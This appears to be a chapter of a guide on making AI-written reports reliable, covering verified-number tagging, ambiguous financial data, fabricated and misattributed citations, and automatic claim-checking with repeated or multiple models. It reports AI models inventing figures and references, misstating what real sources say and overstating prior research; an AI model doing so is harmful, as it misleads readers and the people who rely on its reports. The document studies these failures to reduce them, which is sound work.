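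A model trained to be better with numbers still needs to be given the data. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, trained a small, older model, Mistral 7B, on financial writing and then on financial questions and calculations. They asked each version to summarise 240 financial texts. Invented sums of money appeared in 5.4% of the original model's summaries, 82.5% after training on financial writing, and 90.8% after the questions and calculations. The trained models had learned that financial summaries contain figures, so they supplied some, often the same "USD 3.3 billion" for unrelated texts. Larger current models may do this less often, but the experiment shows that skill at arithmetic doesn't stop a model from inventing the numbers it works with.

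Running code also doesn't show whether it calculates the number the reader wanted. The 3.7% above is the growth from the last quarter of 1972 to the last quarter of 1973. A reader who asks for "growth in 1973" probably wants the growth in total annual output from 1972 to 1973, which is a different number.

### Marking numbers that match the database

A model that has received the right value can still write a different one. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), from the World Bank, proposes a check that doesn't depend on the model copying reliably. The program that displays the answer compares the model's numbers with the database's values and marks the ones that match.

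The database returns each value as a claim record, which contains an identifier, the indicator, the country, the period, the value, the unit and further details such as the dataset's version. The model is instructed to tag every number it takes from a record with that record's identifier. Before the answer appears, the display program looks up the record by its identifier and compares its value with the tagged number. The reader sees a mark that means "verified" if they match and a warning if they don't. A number without a tag gets no mark.

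Whoever sets up the system decides what counts as a match. Call the number that the model wrote *w* and the value in the record *v*. The main rules are:

- **Exact:** w = v
- **Rounded to d decimal places:** round(w, d) = round(v, d)
- **Approximate:** w is within a set margin of v, and the text includes a word such as "about"

Another rule allows for units of scale, so that "5.7 thousand" matches 5,700.

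Solatorio's example is Philippine GDP growth in 2024, with a value of 5.7% in the record. The table applies three possible rules to it.

| What the model writes | Exact | Rounded to one decimal | Rounded to a whole number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7, with a tag | Verified | Verified | Verified |
| 6, with a tag | Warning | Warning | Verified |
| 6.4, with a tag | Warning | Warning | Verified |
| 5.7, without a tag | No mark | No mark | No mark |

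The untagged 5.7 is correct but gets no mark, because the display program has no record to compare it with. The program is designed to show a number as unverified if anything goes wrong with its tag, so a broken tag can't make a false figure look checked. The model can't create the mark by typing a tick or the word "verified", because only the display program can add it.

The rounding rule wrongly accepts 6.4, a number that isn't in Solatorio's example. It rounds both numbers before comparing them, and 6.4 and 5.7 both round to 6. A safer rule would round only the value in the record and require the model to have written exactly that result, w = round(v, d). It would accept 6 and reject 6.4.

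An exact rule, by contrast, can be too strict. When Solatorio ran the system on the Philippine question, the database returned 5.69201612823412 and the model wrote 5.69, so the rule produced a warning for a sensible answer. Solatorio suggests rounding to one decimal place for growth rates and requiring exact matches for doses of medicine.

The method covers only part of what can go wrong. If the model omits its tags, correct numbers appear without marks, and readers may start to ignore the marks. Solatorio reports that early experiments produced tags reasonably often but gives no rate. The method doesn't yet cover numbers calculated from several records, such as ratios, and it can't detect an error in the database. A reader may also take a mark on one number as approval of the whole sentence. In the Philippine run, the model wrote that growth in 2024 "is projected to be" 5.69%, and a check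 on the number can't detect whether "projected" is the right word.

The display program also compares the number with whichever record the model chose. If a model answers a question about 2024 with a tagged number from the 2023 record, the number matches that record and the program marks it. Solatorio's display lets readers open the record's details by pointing at the mark, but they have to think to do it.

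### A right number for the wrong question

A number can match its record and still mislead. Yadav and colleagues, at the financial technology company TIFIN, give the example of someone who asks about the returns of the HDFC Flexi Cap Fund, an Indian mutual fund. Investors can buy it directly or through a distributor, whose commission comes out of the fund each year. Over three years, the direct plan returned 14.72% a year and the distributor's plan 13.97%, a difference of about 29,300 rupees on an investment of one million. Both returns are correct, but the person hasn't said which plan they own.

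A question about returns can have more than one correct answer. Over five years, someone who invested a single sum in the direct plan earned 15.67% a year, while someone who paid in 5,000 rupees a month earned 13.66%.

Yadav and colleagues use the term *frame collapse* for an answer in which the model picks one of these readings without saying so. The figure is real, so it passes a check against the data. They ran three studies to find out how models choose a reading.

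**Ambiguous records.** In the first study, three older models answered questions using a data record. One question was about the net inflow into Indian equity funds, which is the money investors put in minus the money they took out. The record contained only a field named "growth" with the value 84,955. This was the change in the funds' total value, which also rises when share prices rise. GPT-4.1 answered that the net inflow was 84,955 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), nearly three times the true figure of 29,329 crore.

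With ambiguous records like this one, the three models gave 96 wrong answers out of 126. On the same questions with every candidate figure present and clearly labelled, they gave 7 out of 126. Part of this difference arose because the labelled data included the right figure and the ambiguous records didn't. But even without the right figure, a model could have responded with a question for the user or pointed out the problem, and only one of 162 answers from ambiguous records included a question.

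Such errors can reverse a conclusion. In one case, the models concluded that a group of funds had beaten the market because the funds had returned 8.2% and a stock index had returned 7.6%. But the 7.6% left out dividends. With dividends, the index had returned 8.9%, so the funds had done worse.

Five other models took the same test, and four did no better, giving 99 to 113 wrong answers out of 126. The fifth, the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol, gave 38. It usually asked the user or pointed out that the record might not contain the right figure.

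**Several versions of a product.** In the second study, eleven current models received clearly labelled data for both plans but were not told which plan the investor had. Every answer from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol made clear that the result depended on this missing detail. Five other models produced nearly all the answers that chose a plan without saying so. When an answer showed both plans, which one came first depended largely on the order of the columns in the table. Swapping the columns changed the first plan in 61 of 84 pairs of answers. These answers are complete, but a hurried reader may take only the first figure.

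In the third study, models could look up the investor's details before calculating what a sale would pay. One investor lived outside India, so the fund had to withhold tax, and a model that ignored this overstated the payment by about 16,500 rupees. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked up the investor's status in all 15 runs of one test, but in 14 of them it still repeated the result of a calculation tool that assumed the investor lived in India. The tool's arithmetic was correct, but code can't guarantee a correct answer when it relies on a wrong assumption about the investor.

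In the same study, GPT-4.1 applied a tax rule that India had replaced in July 2024. It got the case right all five times when the current rule was in its input, but when it used a tool that applied the old rule, it passed on the tool's wrong answer all five times.

The newest models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, again did better. They looked up the missing fact without prompting and got both cases right in all 20 runs. Yadav and colleagues chose this study's two main models because those models had failed in earlier trials, so the results show how the errors happen but don't measure how often they occur. In the first study, AI models did most of the grading, although a person with financial training agreed with nearly all the grades in a sample of 50.

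A second model doesn't reliably catch these answers either. When GPT-6.1 Sol checked the answers from the first study against the data, it identified 23 of the 44 mislabeled figures. Given a short description of what each field measured, it identified 40. But it still passed 42 of 52 answers that were based on one interpretation of a vague question, with no note that there were others, since each did answer the question as asked.

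### Naming, stating and asking

The first remedy is to name every field for exactly what it measures. For example, a database of Italian statistics should label the value 1.1 "annual change in GDP volume, %" instead of "growth", and include the year (2024) and the release date (22 September 2026). Yadav and colleagues tested this on three small models by renaming the fields without changing the values. Where the new name showed that the record was about a different company, fund or method, wrong labels fell from 42 to 10 out of 54. Where the record held a measure closely related to the right one, such as the change in a fund's value instead of the inflow, they barely fell, from 59 to 57 out of 72. So exact names help most when the mismatch is obvious, and the database should also supply the figure that people ask for.

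More careful questions didn't make up for unclear data. When the researchers rewrote the questions to name the exact field needed, wrong answers fell only from 131 to 130 out of 558.

The second remedy is to state the basis of a figure next to it. If Italy's 1.1% is labeled "in volume", a reader who wanted growth at current prices can notice the mismatch. Yadav and colleagues recommend such labels but haven't tested whether they help readers. A label is worth including when another reading of the figure would change the answer by more than the rounding. For the mutual fund, the label should name the plan, the period and how the investor paid in. A display like Solatorio's could take these details from the claim record and print them beside the verified number, so the model doesn't have to write them.

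When a question doesn't specify the basis for a figure, the model should first look for it in the information it already has, such as the investor's account. If it isn't there, the model can give the main alternatives with their labels. For the fund, the answer would be 14.72% a year for the direct plan and 13.97% for the distributor's plan. The model should ask the user when it has no sensible grounds for an answer, and decline when it can't answer the question from the data.

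A system that asks too many questions is tiresome to use. Yadav and colleagues told a small model, gpt-oss-20b, to state what the user was asking for and what each field measured before it answered. On 53 ambiguous records, its wrong answers fell from 38 to 9, but its fully correct answers also fell from 11 to none, and it asked the user a question in 33 cases, up from 1. It also asked a question in 21 of 53 cases where the data was clearly labelled and it had no need to ask.

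A reporting team can avoid many of these questions by defining common terms in advance. Its instructions to the model might define "growth" as the annual change in GDP volume from the latest official release, and limit clarifying questions to requests that don't fit that definition. The model should still print the definition beside the figure, because readers of the report haven't seen the instructions.

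## Tying statements to sources

Most sentences in a report have no matching database record. They summarise a law, a news event or a research paper, and readers usually need a citation to check them. Many AI products now add citations automatically, but a link alone is weak evidence that the sentence is true. The cited document may not exist, may not contain the claim, or may be a poor source for it.

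### How a cited answer is made

A product that cites its sources usually works in four steps. A search program finds documents, another program selects passages from them, the model drafts an answer from the passages, and then the model or another program adds the citations.

The search can return the wrong document. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, reports that when Radio France asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini drew on a Radio France comedy segment and presented its jokes as fact. The segment was on the right topic and came from a respected broadcaster, so little about it would have led a search program to rank it low.

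A document can also be out of date. In the same study, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. One likely reason is that a death toll rises for weeks, while early articles stay online with their original figures.

A program that selects passages from a document can leave out a limit that the document states. If one paragraph reports a finding and the next says that it holds only for small firms, the program may give the model only the first paragraph. The model may also add facts it recalls from training to a sentence, and the citation at the end then appears to support those facts too.

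In some products, the model writes the number of a passage as it drafts, and a program turns the number into a link. In others, a program compares each finished sentence with the passages and links the closest match. A citation added afterwards shows only that the two texts are similar, not that the sentence came from the passage. A sentence giving Italy's growth in 2024 as 0.7% is very similar to a passage giving it as 0.8%, so such a program could easily link them. Gemini's citation for the comedy segment was further off, leading to a video from the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information in the answer.

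A model that answers without search has no documents to link to, so any reference it gives is recalled and may name a work that doesn't exist.

### Three tests for a citation

*MuninAI* (2026), which describes an AI system for research groups, credits Li and colleagues with distinguishing between checking that a source exists and checking that it supports the claim. Reporting also requires checking that the source is the right authority for the claim, which is usually the current version of what was published by the body that produced the fact. The table applies these three checks to sentences about Italy's growth in 2024. The last source in the table is invented as an example.

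| Sentence | Cited source | Does it exist? | Does it support the sentence? | Is it the right authority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP grew by 1.1% in volume | Istat, release of 22 September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GDP grew by 0.8% in volume | Istat, release of March 2026 | Yes | Yes | No, Istat has since revised the figure |
| GDP grew by 1.1% in volume | Istat, release of March 2026 | Yes | No, it gives 0.8% | No, for the same reason |
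| In September 2026 Istat raised its estimate from 0.7% | Il Post, article on the revision | Yes | Yes | No, Istat's own releases show that the earlier figure was 0.8% |
| GDP grew by 1.1% in volume | "Istat, *Definitive Accounts for 2024*" | No | – | – |

A program can run the first test in seconds. The second requires a person or another model to read the source. The third requires some knowledge of the subject, and a citation can pass the first two tests but fail this one.

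Some citations are partly real. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) distinguishes references to nonexistent papers from references to real papers with a wrong author, year, journal or link. A reference's link and its DOI, the permanent identifier a publisher gives a document, may lead to different papers. A feature in *Nature* (2026) describes a citation that alarmed a researcher named Cabanac. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 but never formally published. The citation named *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint.

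### How often models invent references

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, March 2026) reports on 69,557 citations that ten models wrote without search when asked for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. A program looked up each citation in three databases of scholarly work. The share it classed as invented ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

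These rates somewhat overstate how often the models made up a work. The program scored each citation from 0 to 100 on how well its title, authors and year matched a database record, and any citation scoring below 80 counts as invented in the published rates. Naser had a model with web search check 75 citations that scored between 65 and 79, and it found that 71 were real works cited badly.

The ten models wrote no formal citations in 3,030 answers on the same topics when the prompt didn't ask for any. Every model did worse when asked for recent works than for founding ones, which fits the theory that models make more errors on facts that appear rarely in their training text. It is therefore better not to ask a model without search for references, especially recent ones.

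Naser's models were mostly small or already dated, and the strongest current models do far better. In a 2023 experiment, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews on 42 topics and found that GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its citations and GPT-4 invented 18%. Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models in *The shelf life of LLM findings*. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented citations, although some other models still did. Turner (2026), in a blog post about the results with the same title, reports rates at or near zero for the strongest models.

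This is probably the study behind the 28 November headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past" in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026). The headline is fair for the best models on this kind of request, but not for all models. Queen and Zou tested 50 published findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They call a finding "expired" when the trend across the models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. The original rate for invented citations was 55%, so the finding could count as expired with a rate of 11%, or about one false reference in nine. The label also describes the trend across models, and an office may use a model that invents citations much more often than the trend suggests.

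### Invented references in published papers

The published record looks much worse than the newest models do. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host papers before peer review, and from PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles.

They looked up each title in two large databases, removed items that were not academic works, repaired titles that the software had misread, and finally searched Google Scholar. Some references still had no match, but an unmatched reference isn't necessarily invented. It may contain a typing error or refer to an obscure report. Before language models came into wide use, the unmatched share was fairly stable, so Zhao and colleagues used it as a baseline:

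invented references ≈ unmatched references − the number expected at the earlier rate

By August 2025, when the data end, the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% (about one in 52) on SSRN, which hosts work in social science, law and the humanities. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025.

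The method can't show that any particular reference is invented, and it assumes that ordinary errors stayed as common as before. If authors also began to cite more obscure material after 2022, some of the excess references would be real. But the excess was larger in papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, and in fields where such writing was more common, as we would expect if models were the main cause. The estimate may be too low, because Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it.

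Several papers can cite a work that doesn't exist. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay traced one such reference to papers apparently published in 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT. Google Scholar creates entries from other papers' reference lists, so a made-up work can get its own entry once someone cites it. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have multiplied since 2024.

The invented references were spread thinly over many papers rather than concentrated in a few worthless ones. An estimated 78.8% got past arXiv's moderators, who reject unsuitable papers but don't systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their later journal versions, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

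Other counts also show a steep rise, but they disagree on the amount. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) covers an audit of biomedical papers led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. According to Tay, Topaz's team found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million. That is about one in 24,000 references, whereas Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central is about one in 370. The gap is partly because Topaz's total includes earlier years, when the problem was small. Most of the rest is probably because Topaz's team tried to identify individual fabrications and set aside formatting problems, while Zhao and colleagues counted a statistical excess. The true number is therefore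 quite uncertain.

The rise continued into 2026 at one computing education conference, SIGCSE TS. After manual checks, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counts 3 invented references in the conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

These counts are consistent with Queen and Zou, because a paper published in early 2026 was often written with a 2025 model, and many authors use free or older models. If authors move to the newest models, the number of new fabrications should fall, but that drop has not yet appeared in published counts. Existing fabrications will stay in reference lists and search results, where people and models can copy them.

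### Real sources that do not support the answer

A model can cite a real document and still misreport it. *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes how, in April 2026, Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a paper he had co-written about poetry workshops on environmental change. Claude replied that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a qualitative study that had nothing to do with memory and contained no such figure. Illingworth noticed the error only because he had co-written the paper.

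The EBU and BBC study measured how common sourcing problems were in AI assistants' answers to news questions. Twenty-two public broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. All the broadcasters used the same 30 core questions, chosen from questions their audiences had asked, and some added local ones. Each prompt included a request to use the broadcaster's material where possible.

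Journalists from the broadcasters then graded more than 3,000 answers. The main results come from the 2,709 answers to the core questions. For each answer, the journalists judged five things:

- whether it was accurate, including any direct quotations;
- whether the sources it gave supported its claims;
- whether it separated opinion from fact;
- whether it added opinions and attributed them to the broadcaster;
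- whether it gave a non-expert enough context.

On each point they could record no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. Significant issues were most common in sourcing (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%).

One assistant accounts for much of the sourcing figure.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
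|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Without Gemini, the average share of answers with a significant sourcing issue falls from 31% to 18%, and the share with any significant issue falls from 45% to about 34%, which is still one in three.

A sourcing issue also doesn't mean the answer was false, since journalists could mark an answer down for giving no source or for making a claim about its source that nobody could verify. The 20% rate of accuracy problems is a better guide to how often the content was seriously wrong. The broadcasters want more control over how AI companies use their work, so they have an interest in the result, but they are also well placed to notice when an assistant misreports their work.

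The BBC ran an earlier round alone and published it in February 2025. The share of answers in the BBC's sample with a significant issue fell from 51% in that round to 37% in the new one. In the new round, about half of Gemini's answers in the BBC's sample had a significant issue, compared with 76% across all the broadcasters, so one newsroom's test can be a poor guide to another's results. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 core and local questions (0.5%), down from 3% in the BBC's first round, though refusing would have been better than some of the answers they gave.

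All these products have changed since then, so the 45% can't be taken as a current error rate. In the October 2026 test of chatbots on voting logistics, 14% of answers were still wrong or outdated, though that test used different questions and grading.

Better models don't necessarily describe their sources more faithfully. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, gave six leading systems 40 research questions drawn from newly accepted papers. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Instead, the answers overstated what related papers had established. Across the six systems, the gap between judging correctly and saying so plainly ranged from 30 to 90 percentage points. In a comparison of 22 models, the more capable ones judged the questions more accurately but also had larger gaps.

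When Zyskind asked the models in a separate step to check the full text of the cited papers, they recognised most of these overstatements. Commenting on the biomedical audit in May 2026, a researcher named Hosseini told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased citations are a bigger problem than invented ones, and that we are far from being able to detect them. He is probably right that they are the bigger problem, but Zyskind's result suggests that current models can detect a good share of them if someone runs the check.

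### Finding the right authority

The right source depends on the claim. Radio France's comedy segment is a good source for what the comedian said but a bad one for what Musk did. For another claim, Gemini named a Wikipedia page without linking to it. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in *Le Monde*. A report should cite the document at the end of such a chain, after someone has read it.

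Models tend to cite famous papers. In Naser's audit, the real papers that GPT-5-mini cited had a median of 1,036 citations. Zhao and colleagues found a milder form of this in published work, where papers with invented references also cited more prominent authors in their genuine references. A famous paper may be a good source for an established theory, but it's seldom the best source for a figure that changed recently.

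When a source's journal appears on a blacklist of predatory journals, that is a reason to check the source before deciding whether to remove it. Predatory journals charge authors to publish and provide little or no genuine review. *Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale* (Florath, 2026) compared the references in 167,727 arXiv submissions from 2025 with several lists of suspected predatory journals. It found that 1.15% of submissions with references cited at least one journal that its tool judged predatory. But the lists differed widely, with other evidence confirming 98% of the matches for one list and none for another. Matching journals by name was also unreliable, because 19.6% of the references that the tool first labelled predatory had been linked to evidence about an unrelated publication.

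### Whether readers open the source

A link to a source helps catch errors only if someone opens it. The invented references in journals are fairly strong evidence that people often don't, even when checking is part of their job, because anyone who tried to open one would have found nothing there. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) cites a study by GPTZero, a maker of AI-writing detectors, that found 100 invented citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper.

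Ordinary readers probably open fewer sources than reviewers do. According to the EBU and BBC report, the number of readers reaching the *Financial Times* from search engines has fallen by 25% to 30% as AI products answer more questions directly. This drop doesn't measure how many people click on citations inside an answer, and other changes in search may have contributed to it. But many readers see little reason to check, and just over a third of UK adults in a BBC survey said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, even random citations raised users' trust, so links can make an answer more convincing even if readers don't open them.

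### Designing citations that hold up

A good design should therefore do some of the checking before the reader sees the answer and make the rest as easy as possible.

Showing the supporting passage beside the claim saves the reader from having to find it in the source. The program should copy the passage from the stored document, because a model may change the wording of a quotation. Gemini added words to its quotation from the comedy segment, which a simple comparison with Radio France's transcript would have revealed. The program should also include enough context for the reader to understand the passage. A row from Istat's table of revisions needs its column headings, and a research finding may need the sentence that states its limits.

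A team can keep out unsuitable sources by restricting which documents the system searches. Asking the model to prefer certain sources is less effective. When the broadcasters asked for their own material, Gemini linked to the *Telegraph*. A filter in the search program removes other documents before they reach the model. For a report on Italy's economy, the allowed set might contain Istat, Eurostat and the Bank of Italy, with each Istat release marked as current or replaced. The filter has to check individual documents as well as publishers, or it would still let through a trusted broadcaster's comedy. A narrow set will sometimes lack the answer, and someone has to keep it up to date.

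Automatically resolving identifiers catches most invented references. A program looks up each DOI and compares the title, authors and year in the record with those in the citation. The comparison is necessary because a working DOI may belong to another paper. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, Topaz's team wants publishers to run automatic reference checks before publication. Some false alarms are inevitable. Zhao and colleagues' first search failed to match 4.9% of references, but removing non-academic items and repairing misread titles cut this to 1.54%. A person should look at an unmatched reference before anyone accuses the writer who cited it of making it up.

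It is safer still if the model never writes the reference. *MuninAI* justifies using tagged references by citing Rao and Callison-Burch's study of 931 papers, in which models consistently got the DOI wrong more often than any other field. As in Solatorio's system for numbers, the model writes only a short label, and a program fills in the document's title, date and link from its own records. A label that matches no record produces an error message instead of a convincing but false reference. This guarantees that the document exists, but not that it supports the sentence, so the system still has to check that separately.

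When no source supports a claim, the system should leave the claim out or print "no source found". Zyskind's remedy is similar. A program replaced the model's free-form writing with a fixed answer, built from the model's judgement of whether anyone had studied the question and its separate checks of the cited papers. The share of cases in which GPT-6 Astra clearly reported that a question was open then rose from 8% to 95%.

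Leaving out a claim can mislead. If the system drops "but the sample was small" because it can't find a supporting passage, the remaining sentence is stronger than the evidence justifies. The system should therefore give the editor a list of the claims it removed, with the searches it ran for each one. The editor can then find a source for the missing qualification or cut the finding as well.

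## Automatic checks before publication

Even when every sentence in a draft cites a real document, some of the sentences may be false. A verification layer is a step outside the drafting model that checks claims before a reader sees them. It can consist of other language models, ordinary programs or both, and for prose it usually works like this:

1. Split the draft into claims.
2. Decide which claims need checking.
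3. Find evidence for each one independently of the draft.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
5. Pass the claim, correct it, flag it for a person or delete it.

### One paragraph, five claims

Suppose a model has drafted this paragraph: "Italy's GDP grew by 1.1% in volume in 2024. Istat raised the figure from 0.7% on 22 September 2026. Construction drove the increase, which economists had expected."

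A language model usually splits the text into claims. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) instructs the model to divide a sentence wherever the parts could get different verdicts, and to keep every date, quantity and negation. *PaperTrail* (2026) adds that each claim must make sense by itself, so "the figure" becomes "Istat's estimate of Italy's GDP growth in 2024". The three sentences contain five claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict | Action |
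|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's GDP grew by 1.1% in volume in 2024 | Istat's September 2026 release | Supported | Pass |
| Istat raised its estimate on 22 September 2026 | The same release | Supported | Pass |
| The previous estimate was 0.7% | Istat's March 2026 release, which gives 0.8% | Contradicted | Correct to 0.8% |
| Construction accounted for most of the increase | The March release shows construction falling in 2024, but it predates the increase | Not enough information | Flag |
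| Economists had expected the increase | None found | Not enough information | Delete, since the paragraph doesn't need it |

The third claim shows why the evidence has to be independent. If the drafting model took the 0.7% from Il Post's article, a checker that opened only that article would miss the error.

Automatic checks should keep "contradicted" and "not enough information" as separate labels, as *LLMpedia* (2026) argues, because they call for different actions. A contradicted claim is probably false, while an unsupported one may only need a better search.

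Badly splitting a text into claims can make the checker less accurate, according to research cited in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026). The best methods now rarely distort the text. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) introduces a method called Claimify, and 99% of the claims it extracted followed from the original text. Claimify also identifies sentences with several plausible meanings instead of picking one meaning.

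A team can skip opinions and first check the claims that would do the most harm if they were wrong.

### What an imperfect checker leaves behind

Suppose a draft contains 1,000 claims, of which 50 are wrong. The checker catches 80% of the wrong claims but also flags 5% of the true ones.

wrong claims flagged = 0.80 × 50 = 40

true claims flagged = 0.05 × 950 ≈ 48

claims passed ≈ 1,000 − 88 = 912, of which 10 are wrong

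Of the claims that pass, 1.1% are wrong, compared with 5% in the draft. If reviewers settle all 88 flags correctly and errors are independent, the chance that a 40-claim report has no errors rises from 13% to 67%.

More than half of the flagged claims are true, because the draft had 19 true claims for every false one. That share rises when the draft is more accurate. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims were wrong, the checker would flag 8 of them along with about 50 true ones.

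This calculation assumes that the checker is no more likely to miss the drafting model's errors than other errors. But both models may have learned the same outdated figure or may read the same faulty document. The next table assumes that the checker misses every error it shares with the drafting model and catches 80% of the rest.

| Share of the draft's errors that the checker shares | Errors caught | Errors passed | Error rate among passed claims | True claims among those flagged |
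|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 10 | 1.1% | 54% |
| Half | 20 | 30 | 3.2% | 70% |
| All | 0 | 50 | 5.2% | 100% |

In the last row, the passed claims are slightly less accurate than the draft because the checker held back only true claims. How much a checker has in common with the drafting model therefore matters as much as its average accuracy.

### Asking the same model again

In the simplest check, which needs no outside evidence, a program asks a model the same question several times and treats disagreement between the answers as a warning. The two-answer method that reduced GPT-5's errors on SimpleQA works this way.

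Two answers can differ in wording and mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by grouping answers that imply each other. They then measured how widely the answers spread across the groups:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers all give Italy's growth as 0.7%, the semantic entropy H is 0. If five give 0.7%, three give 0.8% and two give 1.1%, H is about 1.03, which suggests that the model's answer is unreliable.

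Researchers usually score such checks by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect check 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 on the models available when it was introduced. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), it ranged from 0.65 to 0.88 on small open models, depending on the model and the questions. It reached only 0.60 in *BEACON* (2026), where a combination of 31 signals reached 0.82.

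Reports need a check that works on longer text. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had five models write biographies and factual articles, then generated ten more versions of each text. They scored each claim in the original by how strongly the other versions supported it. The best scores had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80.

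Deleting the least consistent half of the claims raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies from 72% to about 90%. But for every 100 original claims, this removed about 27 true ones along with about 23 false ones.

Turning each claim into a question and comparing the answers worked much worse. Bouchard and colleagues give the example of "Katherine Ryan was an actor". If the question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", then "comedian" is also correct, so different answers don't indicate an error.

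Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree cannot catch an error that the model makes every time. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), about 12% of a small model's hallucinations were identical in all ten answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a more serious case, in which GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, answered each of a set of graduate-level science questions 50 times. At least 80% of its answers agreed on 77% of the questions, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

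Newer models can be just as consistently wrong. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of gene data and asked them to select genes by fixed statistical criteria. Each model gave nearly the same list in all ten runs, but some lists contained none of the correct genes.

Ding found that agreement among a model's repeated answers predicted correctness in every comparison, though weakly. A team can therefore use disagreement to decide which claims to check first, but shouldn't pass a claim just because the model repeats it.

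### Asking other models

When models invent references, they mostly invent different ones, because there are countless ways to make up a title. In Naser's audit, only 16.5% of the titles that a single model cited matched a real work, compared with 87.4% of those that two models cited and 95.6% of those that three or more cited.

Models tend to choose the same wrong answer when it is especially plausible. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote provided no way to identify which one.

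Adding more models to a panel helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models provided about as much independent information as two. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one. Using more accurate models does not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they shared more of their errors.

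*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that on reasoning problems, checking answers by consensus between models can work better than using a model trained specifically to grade each step. But an agreement check can't detect an error when all the models give the same wrong answer, and the paper's analysis includes the chance of this as a "shared-error floor".

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show what determines the size of this blind spot for two models. If the first accepts a share p₁ of false claims and the second a share p₂, the share that both accept is

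p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5%. With a correlation of 0.3, both accept about 2.5%, and if the second model's errors are all errors of the first as well, both accept 5%.

A common precaution is to choose a checker from a different model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open-weight models, using two methods of reading a model's verdict from its internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, that share rose slightly. It is therefore better to choose a checker for its accuracy than for coming from a different family.

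They also found that up to 37% of the claims that two models both labeled true were false. But half of the test claims were false, so the share would be much lower in a mostly accurate draft.

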